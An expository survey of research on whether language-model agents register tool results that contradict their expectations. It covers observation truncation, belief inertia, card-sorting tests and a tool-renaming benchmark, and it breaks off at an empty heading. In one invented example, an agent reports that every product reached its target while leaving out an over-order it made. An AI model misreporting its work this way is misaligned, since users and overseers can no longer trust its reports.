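# Whether language-model agents register feedback that contradicts their expectations

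## What it takes for an agent to register a contradiction

In a language-model agent, a language model carries out a task by writing commands that another program runs, then reading the output as text. The agent's plans rest on assumptions about its tools and surroundings, and some of these turn out to be wrong. For example, a service may have changed its data format, a web page may lack the search box the plan relied on, or an earlier step may have failed unnoticed. If the agent does not register that the output contradicts an assumption, it can carry the error into later steps.

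In an invented example, a drinks wholesaler asks an agent to bring thirty products up to 500 bottles each. For each product, the agent calls a stock tool, subtracts the result from 500 and orders the difference. The tool counts bottles for the first ten products, but then a software update makes it count cases of twelve. For the eleventh product, it returns 40, with a new field at the end that reads "unit: case". The warehouse holds 480 bottles of this product, so the agent should order 20. It orders 460 and moves on to the twelfth product.

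No error message appeared, which makes this a quiet failure (a loud one comes with an explicit error). A success score would show only that the stock came out wrong. The new field may never have reached the model, or the model may have overlooked it, or the model may have understood it and still ordered 460. Each cause needs a different fix. Anyone who relies on an agent therefore needs to know which steps current agents perform between receiving a contradictory result and reporting it truthfully, and which aids help with the steps they miss.

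### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call. After a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model answers without a tool call. Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software illustrates the same cycle with an agent that runs a test suite, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports that they pass.

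The program around the model is the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how observations (the results that come back) return to it and when execution may stop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, adopts a formula that spread in early 2026: an agent is a model plus a harness. When an agent fails to register a contradiction, either part can be at fault. Unless a developer adds a check, only the model can compare a result with what it expected, and it may not do so.

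The transcript grows mostly by appending new text. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the server can reuse earlier computation, which saves money. Even when a setting changes halfway through, the harness usually appends a message about the change rather than editing the earlier text. The wholesaler's agent therefore still has ten results in bottles above the one in cases, and the model has to work out which of them reflects the current state. But when space runs short, both companies' harnesses replace older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may be lost. An option in Anthropic's *Context editing* also replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder, so an observation can reach the model at product eleven and be gone by product thirty.

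This append-and-continue design goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They wrote the model's context at step t as the list c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), alternating observations and actions, and let the model add a third kind of entry, a "thought". A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it stays in the context for later steps to use. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of tasks, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this performance instead to close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks. The layout became standard anyway, and so did the problem of agents getting stuck repeating themselves. Yao and colleagues had already seen one agent without thoughts keep trying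 to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain it, and ReAct agents sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions.

### Where the process can stop

An agent can register a contradiction only if the observation reaches the model. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured how often this fails in an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Over 720 runs, the harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model saw them, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the available space. It truncated every long result at a fixed length, so the model never saw the end. Among the truncated results, one field reached the model in 4.7% of calls and another in 99.3%. "Unit: case" is at the end of its result, so a cut like this would remove it.

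How much the cut harms the agent depends on whether it can find the same fact another way. When Sehgal and colleagues restored the cut in a controlled test, the agent still named the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs, because that process was busy enough to appear in other tables, but it needed a median of 68 tool calls, compared with 53 in the repaired version. On a larger production recording, where the agent had no other way to find the fact, it failed in all five runs with the cut and succeeded in three of six without it. These are small samples from one harness and one model, and the rate of cutting varies widely. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, found truncation markers in only 0.92% of 56,164 observations from coding agents, though a count of markers misses any cut that leaves none. Their data also suggest that adding advice to the marker on how to retrieve the rest helps. The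 next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time after a marker with such advice, compared with 44.0% after a bare marker, though there were only 50 bare markers.

Researchers can check this step without asking the model anything. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studies agents that operate a chemistry simulator and searches every tool result for the correct value. It then gives each run on a numerical question three separate labels for whether the agent computed the value, received it, and answered with it.

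If the field does arrive, the agent must recognise that the field conflicts with how it has been reading the numbers. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld that fails at this step. After receiving a description of a table with a knife on it, the agent writes that it still needs to find a knife and goes off to search. The researchers found that such neglect was the most common failure in unsuccessful runs. Recognition is hard to measure because the usual evidence is what the agent writes next. Kraishan (2026), who injected faults into the tools of six models in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, points out that an agent that noticed something but didn't mention it counts as not having noticed.

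An agent can notice a contradiction without revising its belief. The wholesaler's agent might remark that product eleven comes in cases and, three products later, read 35 as 35 bottles. Wang and colleagues measured belief by appending a yes-or-no question to the transcript, such as whether the key is in the box, and taking the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". They then subtracted the same difference with no history present, to remove any bias in the question itself. They did this in 100 cases of neglect, where the agent had ignored its observation. Before the action, the belief was near neutral. After the action, but before its result came back, the model held a strong and wrong belief about the outcome. The result moved the belief slightly towards the truth, but it stayed wrong, which they call belief inertia. When they added a correct description of the surroundings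 to the transcript, the belief became correct and success rose markedly, so the agents could use the fact once they had it in that form. However, the full description also gave the agents more information than a correction of one belief would have. These cases also cannot show how common belief inertia is, because all of them involved neglect.

An agent can also hold a correct belief and act against it, for example by working out that 40 cases make 480 bottles and then ordering 460. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for this in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through a small maze drawn in text. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that a direction was blocked, but chose that direction anyway. They measured the gap as the expected value of the best available action,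 given what the model's internal activations indicate about its position, minus the expected value of the action it took. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning seems to have made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise.

The numbers need some caution because Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the model's own choices, and the fitted values predicted new choices among four directions only 29.2% of the time before the model reasoned and 45.2% after. The model also saw no record of its earlier moves, so the maze can test whether the model acts on its beliefs but not whether it learns from a failed move.

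The last step is to report the contradiction to the user. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, whatever the state of the environment. The wholesaler's agent could catch the change at product fifteen, convert correctly from then on, and still report that all thirty products stand at 500 bottles, without mentioning the 940 of product eleven. Scores based on the final state of the environment can miss a wrong report, because a wrong number that an agent only reads changes what it tells the user but not the environment. When Kraishan corrupted a tool's return value, the runs ended in the expected state 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% agreement between two runs with no fault, even though the agents had let the wrong value pass in 41% of those trials.

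### Forms of expectation, causes of mismatch

An agent's expectation can take three forms, each of which leaves different evidence. The most basic is a probability. A language model assigns one to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including the tokens of a result it is about to read, and a token with a low probability has high surprisal. The model assigns these probabilities whether or not anyone asks it for a prediction. High surprisal doesn't always indicate a contradiction, since an unusual product name is improbable too.

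A written prediction, such as "the tool will return between 100 and 400 bottles", is easier to use because a person or a program can compare the result with it. It requires extra text, and it covers only what the agent thought to predict. In the wholesaler's case, the agent might well have predicted the number and not the unit.

Most expectations are probably never written down, because they are built into the plan. "Subtract the answer from 500" assumes that the answer is a number of bottles. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites, where it had to choose from a list of the actions each page offered. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Most often, the model tried to use a search or "explore" control that suited its strategy but did not exist on the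 page. Asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a missing search field when it needed to click a link marked "Shop". An action like that at least fails on a website, whereas the stock tool carries out the wrong subtraction without returning an error.

Once the agent has recognised a mismatch, the right response depends on its cause.

| Cause | In the stock example | Fitting response |
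|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | The tool now counts in cases | Convert from here on; recheck orders placed since the change |
| Passing fault | The tool returned an outdated number once | Call again; keep the old reading of the tool |
| The agent's own mistake | It asked for the wrong product code | Correct the call; leave beliefs about the tool alone |

An agent can go wrong by mistaking a lasting change for a glitch, or a glitch for a lasting change. If it retries after a lasting change, it will keep getting the same answer. If it revises its picture of the tool after a single glitch, it will misread the good results that follow. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) draws a similar distinction in research on human surprise, separating measures of how badly an observation fits a prediction from measures of how probable it is that the environment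 has changed. In the paper's model, the environment changes at each step with probability p_c. If it changes, the hidden quantity behind the observations is drawn afresh, and what the observer had learned about it no longer holds. Otherwise, the quantity stays the same and the unexpected observation was just a rare one. A single observation often can't show which of the two happened, but the next few usually can, and many tools are easy to call again.

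When a run fails, people tend to be too slow to suspect the agent's own mistakes. Yao and colleagues manually reviewed 50 failed ReAct runs on a question-answering test. They attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including failure to stop repeating steps, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. The model was PaLM-540B, which is long superseded, so the proportions may be different for newer models.

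### Hit rates, false alarms and AUROC

Two numbers are needed to show that an agent notices contradictions. The hit rate is the share of real contradictions that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary results that it flags. The hit rate isn't enough by itself, because an agent that flagged every result would have a perfect hit rate without telling contradictions from ordinary results. In Kraishan's experiment, the agents treated a silently corrupted value as a problem in 58.8% of trials, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

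Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Aghzal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their web agent's internal activations, taken before the agent had written anything, to predict whether its next action would be invalid, meaning one the page did not offer. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80, so it ranked a random invalid action above a random valid one four times out of five.

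A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful if contradictions are rare. Suppose 1% of the results an agent receives are wrong, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 results, it flags nine of the ten wrong ones and 99 correct ones. Only about one alarm in twelve is real, so an agent or person who has to check them all may soon start ignoring them.

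## Testing with changed rules, stated or unannounced

A tester can create a contradiction on purpose with a counterfactual rule variant, which is a task the model knows well with one rule changed, and check whether the model's answers follow the new rule or the old habit. This is easier than waiting for a contradiction to arise by chance, which may take a long time, and the tester may not notice the ones the agent missed. If the tester announces the change, the test shows whether the model can act against habit once it knows the new rule. Leaving the model to infer the change from feedback also tests whether it notices.

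### Announcing the change

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered eleven familiar tasks and told models the new rules. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. The sum 35 + 28 is then 64, but a model that uses ordinary base-ten arithmetic answers 63. Another task swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess and asked whether an opening was legal. Moving a knight to f3 is one of the most common first moves in normal chess, but a knight that starts on a bishop's square can't reach f3 in one move. GPT-4 and the other models had some success on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals.

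Those models are long out of date, but the study's controls still matter. A wrong sum in base nine might only mean that the model doesn't know what base nine is. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a simple question about the altered rule, such as which number comes next in base nine or where the knights start. A model that passes the check but fails the task has understood the rule without applying it. They also ran a matched, unaltered version of each task, because a low score on altered chess is weak evidence of habit if the model also judges normal openings badly.

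Both controls work for agents. In the wholesaler example, the tester could announce after the tenth product that the stock tool now counts cases of twelve, then ask the agent how many bottles a result of 40 means before it places the order. If the agent answers 480 but orders 460, it knew the rule but didn't apply it. For the matched run, the fairer comparison is an agent whose tool has counted cases since the first product, because it has to do the same arithmetic but has no earlier results in bottles to mislead it. A run in which the tool counts bottles throughout is easier, since it needs no multiplication.

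For current models, the nearest equivalent comes from Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, who altered scientific laws. In their Identification task, the prompt contains both the familiar law g(x) and the altered law g′(x), joined in one formula:

G(x; s) = (1 − s) g(x) + s g′(x)

A hidden switch, s, is 0 if the familiar law holds and 1 if the altered one does. The model sees four measurements and has to submit the right formula. Unlike Wu and colleagues, the researchers don't tell the model which law applies, but they give it both in writing, so it only has to choose the one that fits the measurements.

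The strongest models did this about as well for altered laws as for familiar ones. On laws from the history of science, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra submitted the exact formula in 82–98% of runs when the familiar law held and 85–97% when the altered one did. Four other models succeeded about half as often on the altered laws as on the familiar ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, fell from 90% to 40%. The ninth model, Qwen3.6 Plus, succeeded in only 37% of runs on the familiar laws, so its 2% on the altered ones is hard to attribute to habit. Knowing a famous law no longer seems to hinder at least the strongest models much when the alternative is written out for them.

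### Leaving the change unannounced: the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Psychologists developed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in the 1940s to measure how flexibly people change their approach. Four reference cards stay in view, for example one red circle, two green triangles, three blue crosses and four yellow stars. The participant matches each new card to one of the four. A hidden rule determines whether the cards should be matched by colour, shape or number. The tester says only "correct" or "incorrect". After a run of correct answers, often ten, the tester changes the rule without announcing it.

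The invented run below starts with the tenth correct answer under the colour rule. The rule then changes to shape.

| Turn | New card | Active rule | Participant matches it to | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Three red triangles | Colour | One red circle (by colour) | Correct |
| 11 | One green star | Shape | Two green triangles (by colour) | Incorrect |
| 12 | Two yellow circles | Shape | Four yellow stars (by colour) | Incorrect |
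| 13 | Four blue triangles | Shape | Four yellow stars (by number) | Incorrect |
| 14 | One yellow cross | Shape | Three blue crosses (by shape) | Correct |

At turn 11, the participant could not have known that the rule had changed. By turn 12, the feedback had already ruled out colour, so sorting by colour again is a perseverative error. The sort at turn 13 is also wrong, but it is a reasonable attempt at a new rule.

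Studies count perseverative errors differently. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, count every answer that follows the previous rule, so this run has two, at turns 11 and 12. Under that definition, even a perfect player will usually make some. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, count only answers that return to a rule that feedback has excluded since the last change. They divide that count by the number of turns on which at least one rule was already excluded. In this run, those are turns 12 to 14, and one of the three answers is perseverative, so the rate is 0.33.

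A low count of perseverative errors can also be misleading. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered directly from pictures of the cards, Hao and colleagues recorded only 1.7 perseverative errors per 64 cards, but 40 errors of other kinds. The model rarely followed any rule long enough to continue with it after the rule changed.

Cards can also be ambiguous. A card with two green stars matches the card with two green triangles by both colour and number, so "correct" doesn't reveal which rule is active. Haznitrama and colleagues built three versions of the test: one with no ambiguous cards, one where only the first card after a rule change is ambiguous, and one where every card except that first one is ambiguous. The last version requires the model to combine feedback from several turns. They don't give separate scores for the three versions, so the effect of ambiguity remains unknown.

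The test is fairly lenient, because agents receive an explicit "incorrect" after every wrong answer and only the cause is hidden. As with the wholesaler's order, a wrong match doesn't show which step failed.

### Why the card-sorting results conflict

Published results range from far below human level to slightly above it, though each study uses its own measure. The scores below are for cards described in text. At the low end, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 102 cards to six open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families.

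| Study | Models | How they answered | Model scores | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Six open-weight models | Option number only | 27–44% of cards correct | 70–80% |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Directly | 0.06–0.10 of the maximum number of completed rules | 0.95 |
| Hao and colleagues | The same three | After step-by-step reasoning | 0.92–1.00 | 0.95 |
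| Haznitrama and colleagues | Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | After reasoning | 0.10–0.83 on the harder version | 0.79, or 0.83 with past turns in view |

Whether the models reasoned before answering accounts for much of the conflict between the studies. Hao and colleagues changed only this between their two conditions, and the same models went from completing almost no rules to matching people. De Langis and colleagues left reasoning out because the human test asks people to answer quickly. Their models did not improve the longer a rule stayed in force, and accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Between 31% and 50% of all answers followed the previous rule. Leaving reasoning out may be fair when comparing models with people, but it makes the result a poor guide to agents that reason before they act.

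Some models do poorly even when they reason. All ten models in the 2026 study reasoned, and seven scored between 0.75 and 0.83 on the harder version, which adds background colour as a fourth possible rule. The three open-weight models scored 0.10, 0.23 and 0.31. One of them, Qwen3-VL-235B, followed an already excluded rule on about half of the turns where that mistake was possible. Another, GLM 4.5V, scored 0.77 with three possible rules but 0.31 with four. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that, on picture cards, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, either by drifting away from it or by returning to one they had seen fail.

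The best scores are close to the limit of what the test can measure. In this version, a rule is complete after five correct answers in a row, and the score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses it took. A player who makes one error per rule, just enough to discover the change, scores 5/6, or 0.83. On picture cards with three possible rules, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.86, which corresponds to five errors across six rules. Because the test is this easy for the best models, it can confirm that they respond to plain feedback but can't rank them.

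Scores also depend on whether the cards are presented as text or pictures. On the harder version, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.83 with text and 0.08 with pictures, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with pictures. A model that misreads a card may be told "incorrect" after applying the right rule, and then abandon it. Hao and colleagues checked for misreadings by asking their models to describe the cards. GPT-4o got every colour and shape right and 97% of the numbers of symbols, but it completed an average of only 2.5 rules with pictures, compared with 4.6 with text. Hao and colleagues suggest that a few misreadings are enough to disrupt the search for the rule.

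Small details of the prompt can also change the results. Hao and colleagues normally told the models that no rule would combine several features. When they removed that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 completed rules to 2.6, GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 5.0 to 4.7. The models may have spent their turns on complicated rules that the sentence had excluded. One worked example in the study by de Langis and colleagues looks wrong. The original prompt, as printed in the appendix, illustrates sorting by count by matching two yellow triangles to four green triangles, which is a match by shape. This could have confused the models, though it probably can't explain the whole gap.

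The effect of a warning is less clear. Haznitrama and colleagues told every model that "incorrect" meant either a mistake or a changed rule, so the models had the right hypothesis in advance. De Langis and colleagues used three wordings of their instructions, only one of which mentions that the rule may change, but their main results pool all three. None of these studies compares the same model with and without the warning while holding everything else fixed. That comparison is easy to run, and anyone testing an agent for deployment should include the condition without a warning, because a tool may change without anyone knowing in advance.

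Even without a warning, a model can expect the rule to change if it recognises the test, which is famous. Hao and colleagues therefore wrote a version about alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. Models again scored poorly when they answered directly and highly when they reasoned first. This makes it unlikely that they were just recalling material about the card test, although they could have recognised the sequence of feedback and rule changes, which was identical.

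### Discovering an altered law

In card sorting, the model has only three or four rules to choose from, so once it gives up the old one, the new one is easy to find. An agent whose tool has changed often has no such list. SciGame's harder task, Discovery, is closer to this situation. The agent gets a description of an experiment and some measurements, but no candidate formulas, and has to submit a formula that predicts the results for new inputs. It reads in its instructions that the world "may differ from familiar laws", but doesn't know whether anything has changed.

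Zhao and colleagues used 20 historical laws and 24 relations from papers that appeared between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. Each also has an altered version. For example, a pendulum's period normally depends on its length and not on the mass of the bob, but in the altered version it depends on both. A run meets the weaker of two scoring standards if every prediction on a hidden set of inputs is within a set tolerance. The strict standard also requires the exact formula.

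With four measurements at fixed inputs, the reported average success on the historical laws was 58.6% by the strict standard, although the nine models' published scores average about 52%. Every model scored zero on the altered versions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may fail to accept the altered laws because they already know the familiar ones.

The best models' results look different under the weaker standard, which requires only that predictions fall within tolerance. With fixed inputs, the average still drops steeply, from about 84% on the historical laws to 14% on the altered ones. But when GPT-6 Astra could choose its own inputs, its predictions were within tolerance in 95% of runs on the altered laws, even though it found the exact formula in only one run out of 60. An agent that predicts the altered pendulum accurately can't still be relying on the old law. It has registered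 the contradiction and replaced the old law with another that fits the data, often a polynomial instead of the true equation. The weaker standard is therefore more relevant for judging whether an agent notices a change.

The same caution applies to the recent laws. On the altered versions, GPT-6 Astra met the strict standard in 7 of 72 runs (9.7%) with fixed inputs and 12 of 72 (16.7%) when it chose its own. By the weaker standard, its score rose from 41.7% to 98.6%. When it chose its own inputs on the unaltered recent laws, its strict score was 19.4%, hardly better than on the altered ones, so most of the remaining difficulty was in finding any exact formula.

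Besides choosing its inputs, an agent that ran its own experiments could take as many measurements as it wanted, and had to keep at least two hypotheses and predict each result under both. When Zhao and colleagues compared equal numbers of measurements on the altered recent laws, fixed inputs gave better results. With eight measurements, GPT-6 Astra met the weaker standard in 65.3% of runs with fixed inputs, but in only 30.6% when it chose them. Most successes with self-chosen inputs took 9 to 64 measurements. Some weaker models did worse when they chose the inputs. GPT-5.6 Terra's strict score on the altered recent laws fell from 8.3% to 1.4%, perhaps partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to choose tests that suit the current hypothesis.

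The altered laws also seem inherently harder. For the pendulum, the alterations include a dependence on mass, an additional exponent and an interaction between length and mass, apparently all at once. Four measurements may be too few to determine such a formula, whatever the agent expects. Results on the recent laws support this explanation. The models are unlikely to have memorised these laws, yet with fixed inputs the reported strict average still fell from 21.3% on the originals to 8.9% on the altered versions. Memory of the particular laws probably can't explain that drop, though general expectations about what physical laws look like could explain some of it.

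Memory also raises scores on the original historical laws. With no measurements, GPT-6 Astra met the weaker standard in 56.7% of runs on those laws and in none on their altered versions. So part of the gap exists because memory helps on the original laws, and that part isn't evidence that memory lowers scores on the altered ones.

A further control could test whether the agent fails out of habit or because the altered formula is difficult. The tester would keep the formula and the measurements but remove every reference to pendulums, calling the inputs A and B. If the agent did just as badly, the formula would be the problem, but if it did better, the familiar description must have been hurting its performance. The same method would work for mapping drift, a change in which of an agent's tool names performs which function. The tester can compare how the agent performs when a tool has a familiar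 name and when an identical tool has a meaningless one.

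## Changing tools and environments in the middle of a task

When an agent's tools work normally at first, each successful call gives it more reason to expect the next one to work the same way. A tester can then change a tool or the environment partway through and see how long the agent keeps acting on the old evidence. This resembles a software update during a long job more closely than card sorting does.

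### Designing the change

The agent first has to learn how the environment works, and the tester needs evidence that it has. In the wholesaler example, ten correct orders would be enough. If the agent never understood the stock tool, its errors after the change wouldn't show whether it had noticed the change.

The tester then changes one tool or one feature of the environment and records when the change happened. As in card-sorting tests, errors count only after the first result that contradicts the agent's expectation.

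The task must also remain solvable. If the stock tool starts reporting quantities in cases, the agent must be able to find this out, for example from a unit field or a catalogue page. Running a scripted solution written for the changed setup can confirm that the task still fits within the step limit.

The tester needs matched runs without the change, since agents can get worse anyway as the transcript grows. Repeating both versions several times shows how much the results vary by chance.

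The type of change determines what the test can isolate.

| Change | In the stock example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| New name, same function | "get_stock" becomes "fetch_inventory", and the old name returns an error | Whether the agent switches to the current tool list after a clear error |
| Functions swapped between names | "get_stock" returns prices and "get_price" returns stock | Whether the agent can tell from a result that a different function answered |
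| Same name, new behaviour | "get_stock" counts cases | Whether the agent revises its beliefs about a tool it still needs |
| Random failures | One call in seven times out | Whether the agent retries a working tool or abandons it |

Real systems can change in several of these ways at once. A test that combines changes is more realistic, but the tester can't tell which change caused a failure without also testing each one alone.

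### ScrambleToolBench

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 simulated tools for system administration, such as reading a file or pinging a server. Every tool had a meaningless name like fn_3d8a, and the tool list left out the parameters. An agent that called a tool with the wrong parameters got an error listing the right ones, also under meaningless labels. The output fields had coded labels too, but each label stayed with its function, so an agent could use it to recognize a function that had moved to another name.

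An episode consisted of five tasks, each of which needed four tools and allowed 100 actions. The transcript carried over between tasks, so agents could reuse what they had learned. The researchers ran 15 models through 20 episodes in each of six conditions. The first used ordinary tool names and the second scrambled them. The next three each added one difficulty to the scrambled version:

- **Drift:** before each new task, seven of the 28 names exchanged functions in a cycle.
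- **Timeouts:** 15% of valid calls returned a timeout message, without using up an action.
- **Time window:** after a trigger command, the agent had ten actions to finish, with a visible countdown.

The sixth condition combined all three. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent solved all five tasks.

| Model | Ordinary names | Scrambled | Drift | Timeouts | Time window | All three |
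|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 models | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 19 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

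Mean completion fell by 61 percentage points when the names were made meaningless and by only 9 more when they also drifted. Six models completed no scrambled episodes even without drift, and three completed only 5–10%, so drift could hardly make them worse. Among the other six, drift lowered mean completion from 77% to 57%.

Those six models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every drift episode and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 45% to zero. Each condition had 20 episodes, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop was two episodes, which could be chance.

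The combined condition was much harder, even for the best models. One likely reason is that Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 37 actions per task after the first when names drifted, and a ten-action window leaves little room for that much searching. The completion rate also exaggerates the drop, because an episode counts as failed if any one of its tasks fails. Claude Sonnet 5 still solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 4.05.

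Toh and colleagues suggest that agents also found it harder to tell a temporary fault from a lasting change when both occurred. For example, GPT-5.4 eventually retried 58.6% of the calls that timed out when timeouts were the only difficulty, but 43.6% when lasting changes also occurred. The evidence for a general pattern is weak, because this retry rate fell for eight of the 15 models and rose for seven, including Claude Sonnet 5.

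The researchers measured belief inertia by counting stale calls, which are calls to a name that no longer performs its old function. Qwen 3.6 27B made the most, at 3.67 per task in the drift condition. In one episode, it had been searching for files with fn_fc40, which began returning empty results after a drift. The model kept calling it with different search patterns, guessing that the file's name might end in a number. The failure was easy to miss because an empty list is a normal search result.

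However, a low count of stale calls doesn't show that an agent adapts well. An agent that gives up early makes few stale calls, and at least one is often unavoidable because an agent may have to call a tool by its old name to discover that the name has changed. GPT-5.4 made 0.83 stale calls per task and completed no drift episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 and completed them all.

### Cycle tracing and exhaustive search

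Because the moved names exchange functions among themselves, an agent that remembers the old arrangement can find a missing function quickly. Toh and colleagues call this method cycle tracing. Suppose there are twelve tools and four of them have moved:

| Name | Old function | New function |
|---|---|---|
| fn_a | Read a file | Decode text |
| fn_b | Ping a server | Read a file |
| fn_c | List users | Ping a server |
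| fn_d | Decode text | List users |

The agent needs to read a file, so it calls fn_a, but the result comes from the decoder. The decoder used to be at fn_d and can't be in two places, so fn_d must now do something else, and the agent tries it next. It gets the list of users, which used to be at fn_c. Calling fn_c produces a ping, which used to be at fn_b, so the agent calls fn_b, which reads the file. The drift added three calls. Trying the other eleven names in random order would have added six on average and eleven at worst.

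In general, tracing a cycle of k names takes k − 1 extra calls, while a random search through M names takes an average of M/2. In the benchmark, k is 7 and M is 28, so the costs are 6 and 14 calls. Each task needs four functions, and the probability that at least one of them has just moved is

1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4) ≈ 0.71

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. One trip around the cycle finds every function that moved, so tracing should add about 0.71 × 6, or 4.25, actions per task.

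In the second to fifth tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 28.7 actions with drift and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 36.9, compared with the five that a fully informed agent needs without drift. Toh and colleagues calculate that the excess was 5.6 and 7.5 times the number of extra actions that tracing requires. Drift didn't cause all of the excess, because the same models averaged 9.8 and 16.4 actions on these tasks without it. Subtracting those figures leaves about 19 and 21 extra actions, or between four and five times as many as tracing requires. This comparison is still somewhat unfair to the agents, since tracing requires a complete map and they had successfully used only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools by the end of the first task.

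The sequence of calls is better evidence that the models weren't tracing the cycle. After finding that a name had changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro called the next name in the cycle within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% if it had chosen at random among the names it knew. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% for random choice.

These results measure how efficiently agents recover, not whether they notice the change. To complete the drift episodes, Claude Sonnet 5 must have noticed that names had moved and found the new ones, though its search was wasteful. Real updates probably rarely shuffle names in a closed cycle, so few deployed agents will need this method.

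### More reasoning and written notes

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate under drift from 10% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 60% to 100%. At the low setting, Gemini failed by giving up early, while Claude ran out of actions.

Toh and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning only makes the search more exhaustive, while using many more tokens. Their data support the claim about search better than the claim about tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the cycle no more often at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but it repeated fewer calls. Gemini used almost the same number of tokens per solved task at every setting, and Claude used the most at the low setting, partly because failed episodes also use tokens. In a changing environment, a higher reasoning setting may therefore use few or no extra tokens per finished task.

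The researchers also gave four models a persistent memory. The memory held notes on what each tool name did, with a confidence level, and on how to carry out each task. The harness put these notes into the prompt at every step, and the model could update them along with its next action. Under drift, completion rose by an average of 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, from 35% to 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 90% to 100%.

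But notes can also preserve outdated beliefs. With memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5's stale calls rose from 2.38 to 2.76 per task, even though it completed more episodes. Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 3.67 to 2.05. In one episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the names might have moved and decided to clear its notes on the tools. Clearing them removes stale entries, but each drift changes only a quarter of the names, so most of the discarded notes may still be correct. It might be better to mark all the entries as uncertain and correct them one at a time as results come in, but Toh and colleagues did not test this.

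### Old names learned in training

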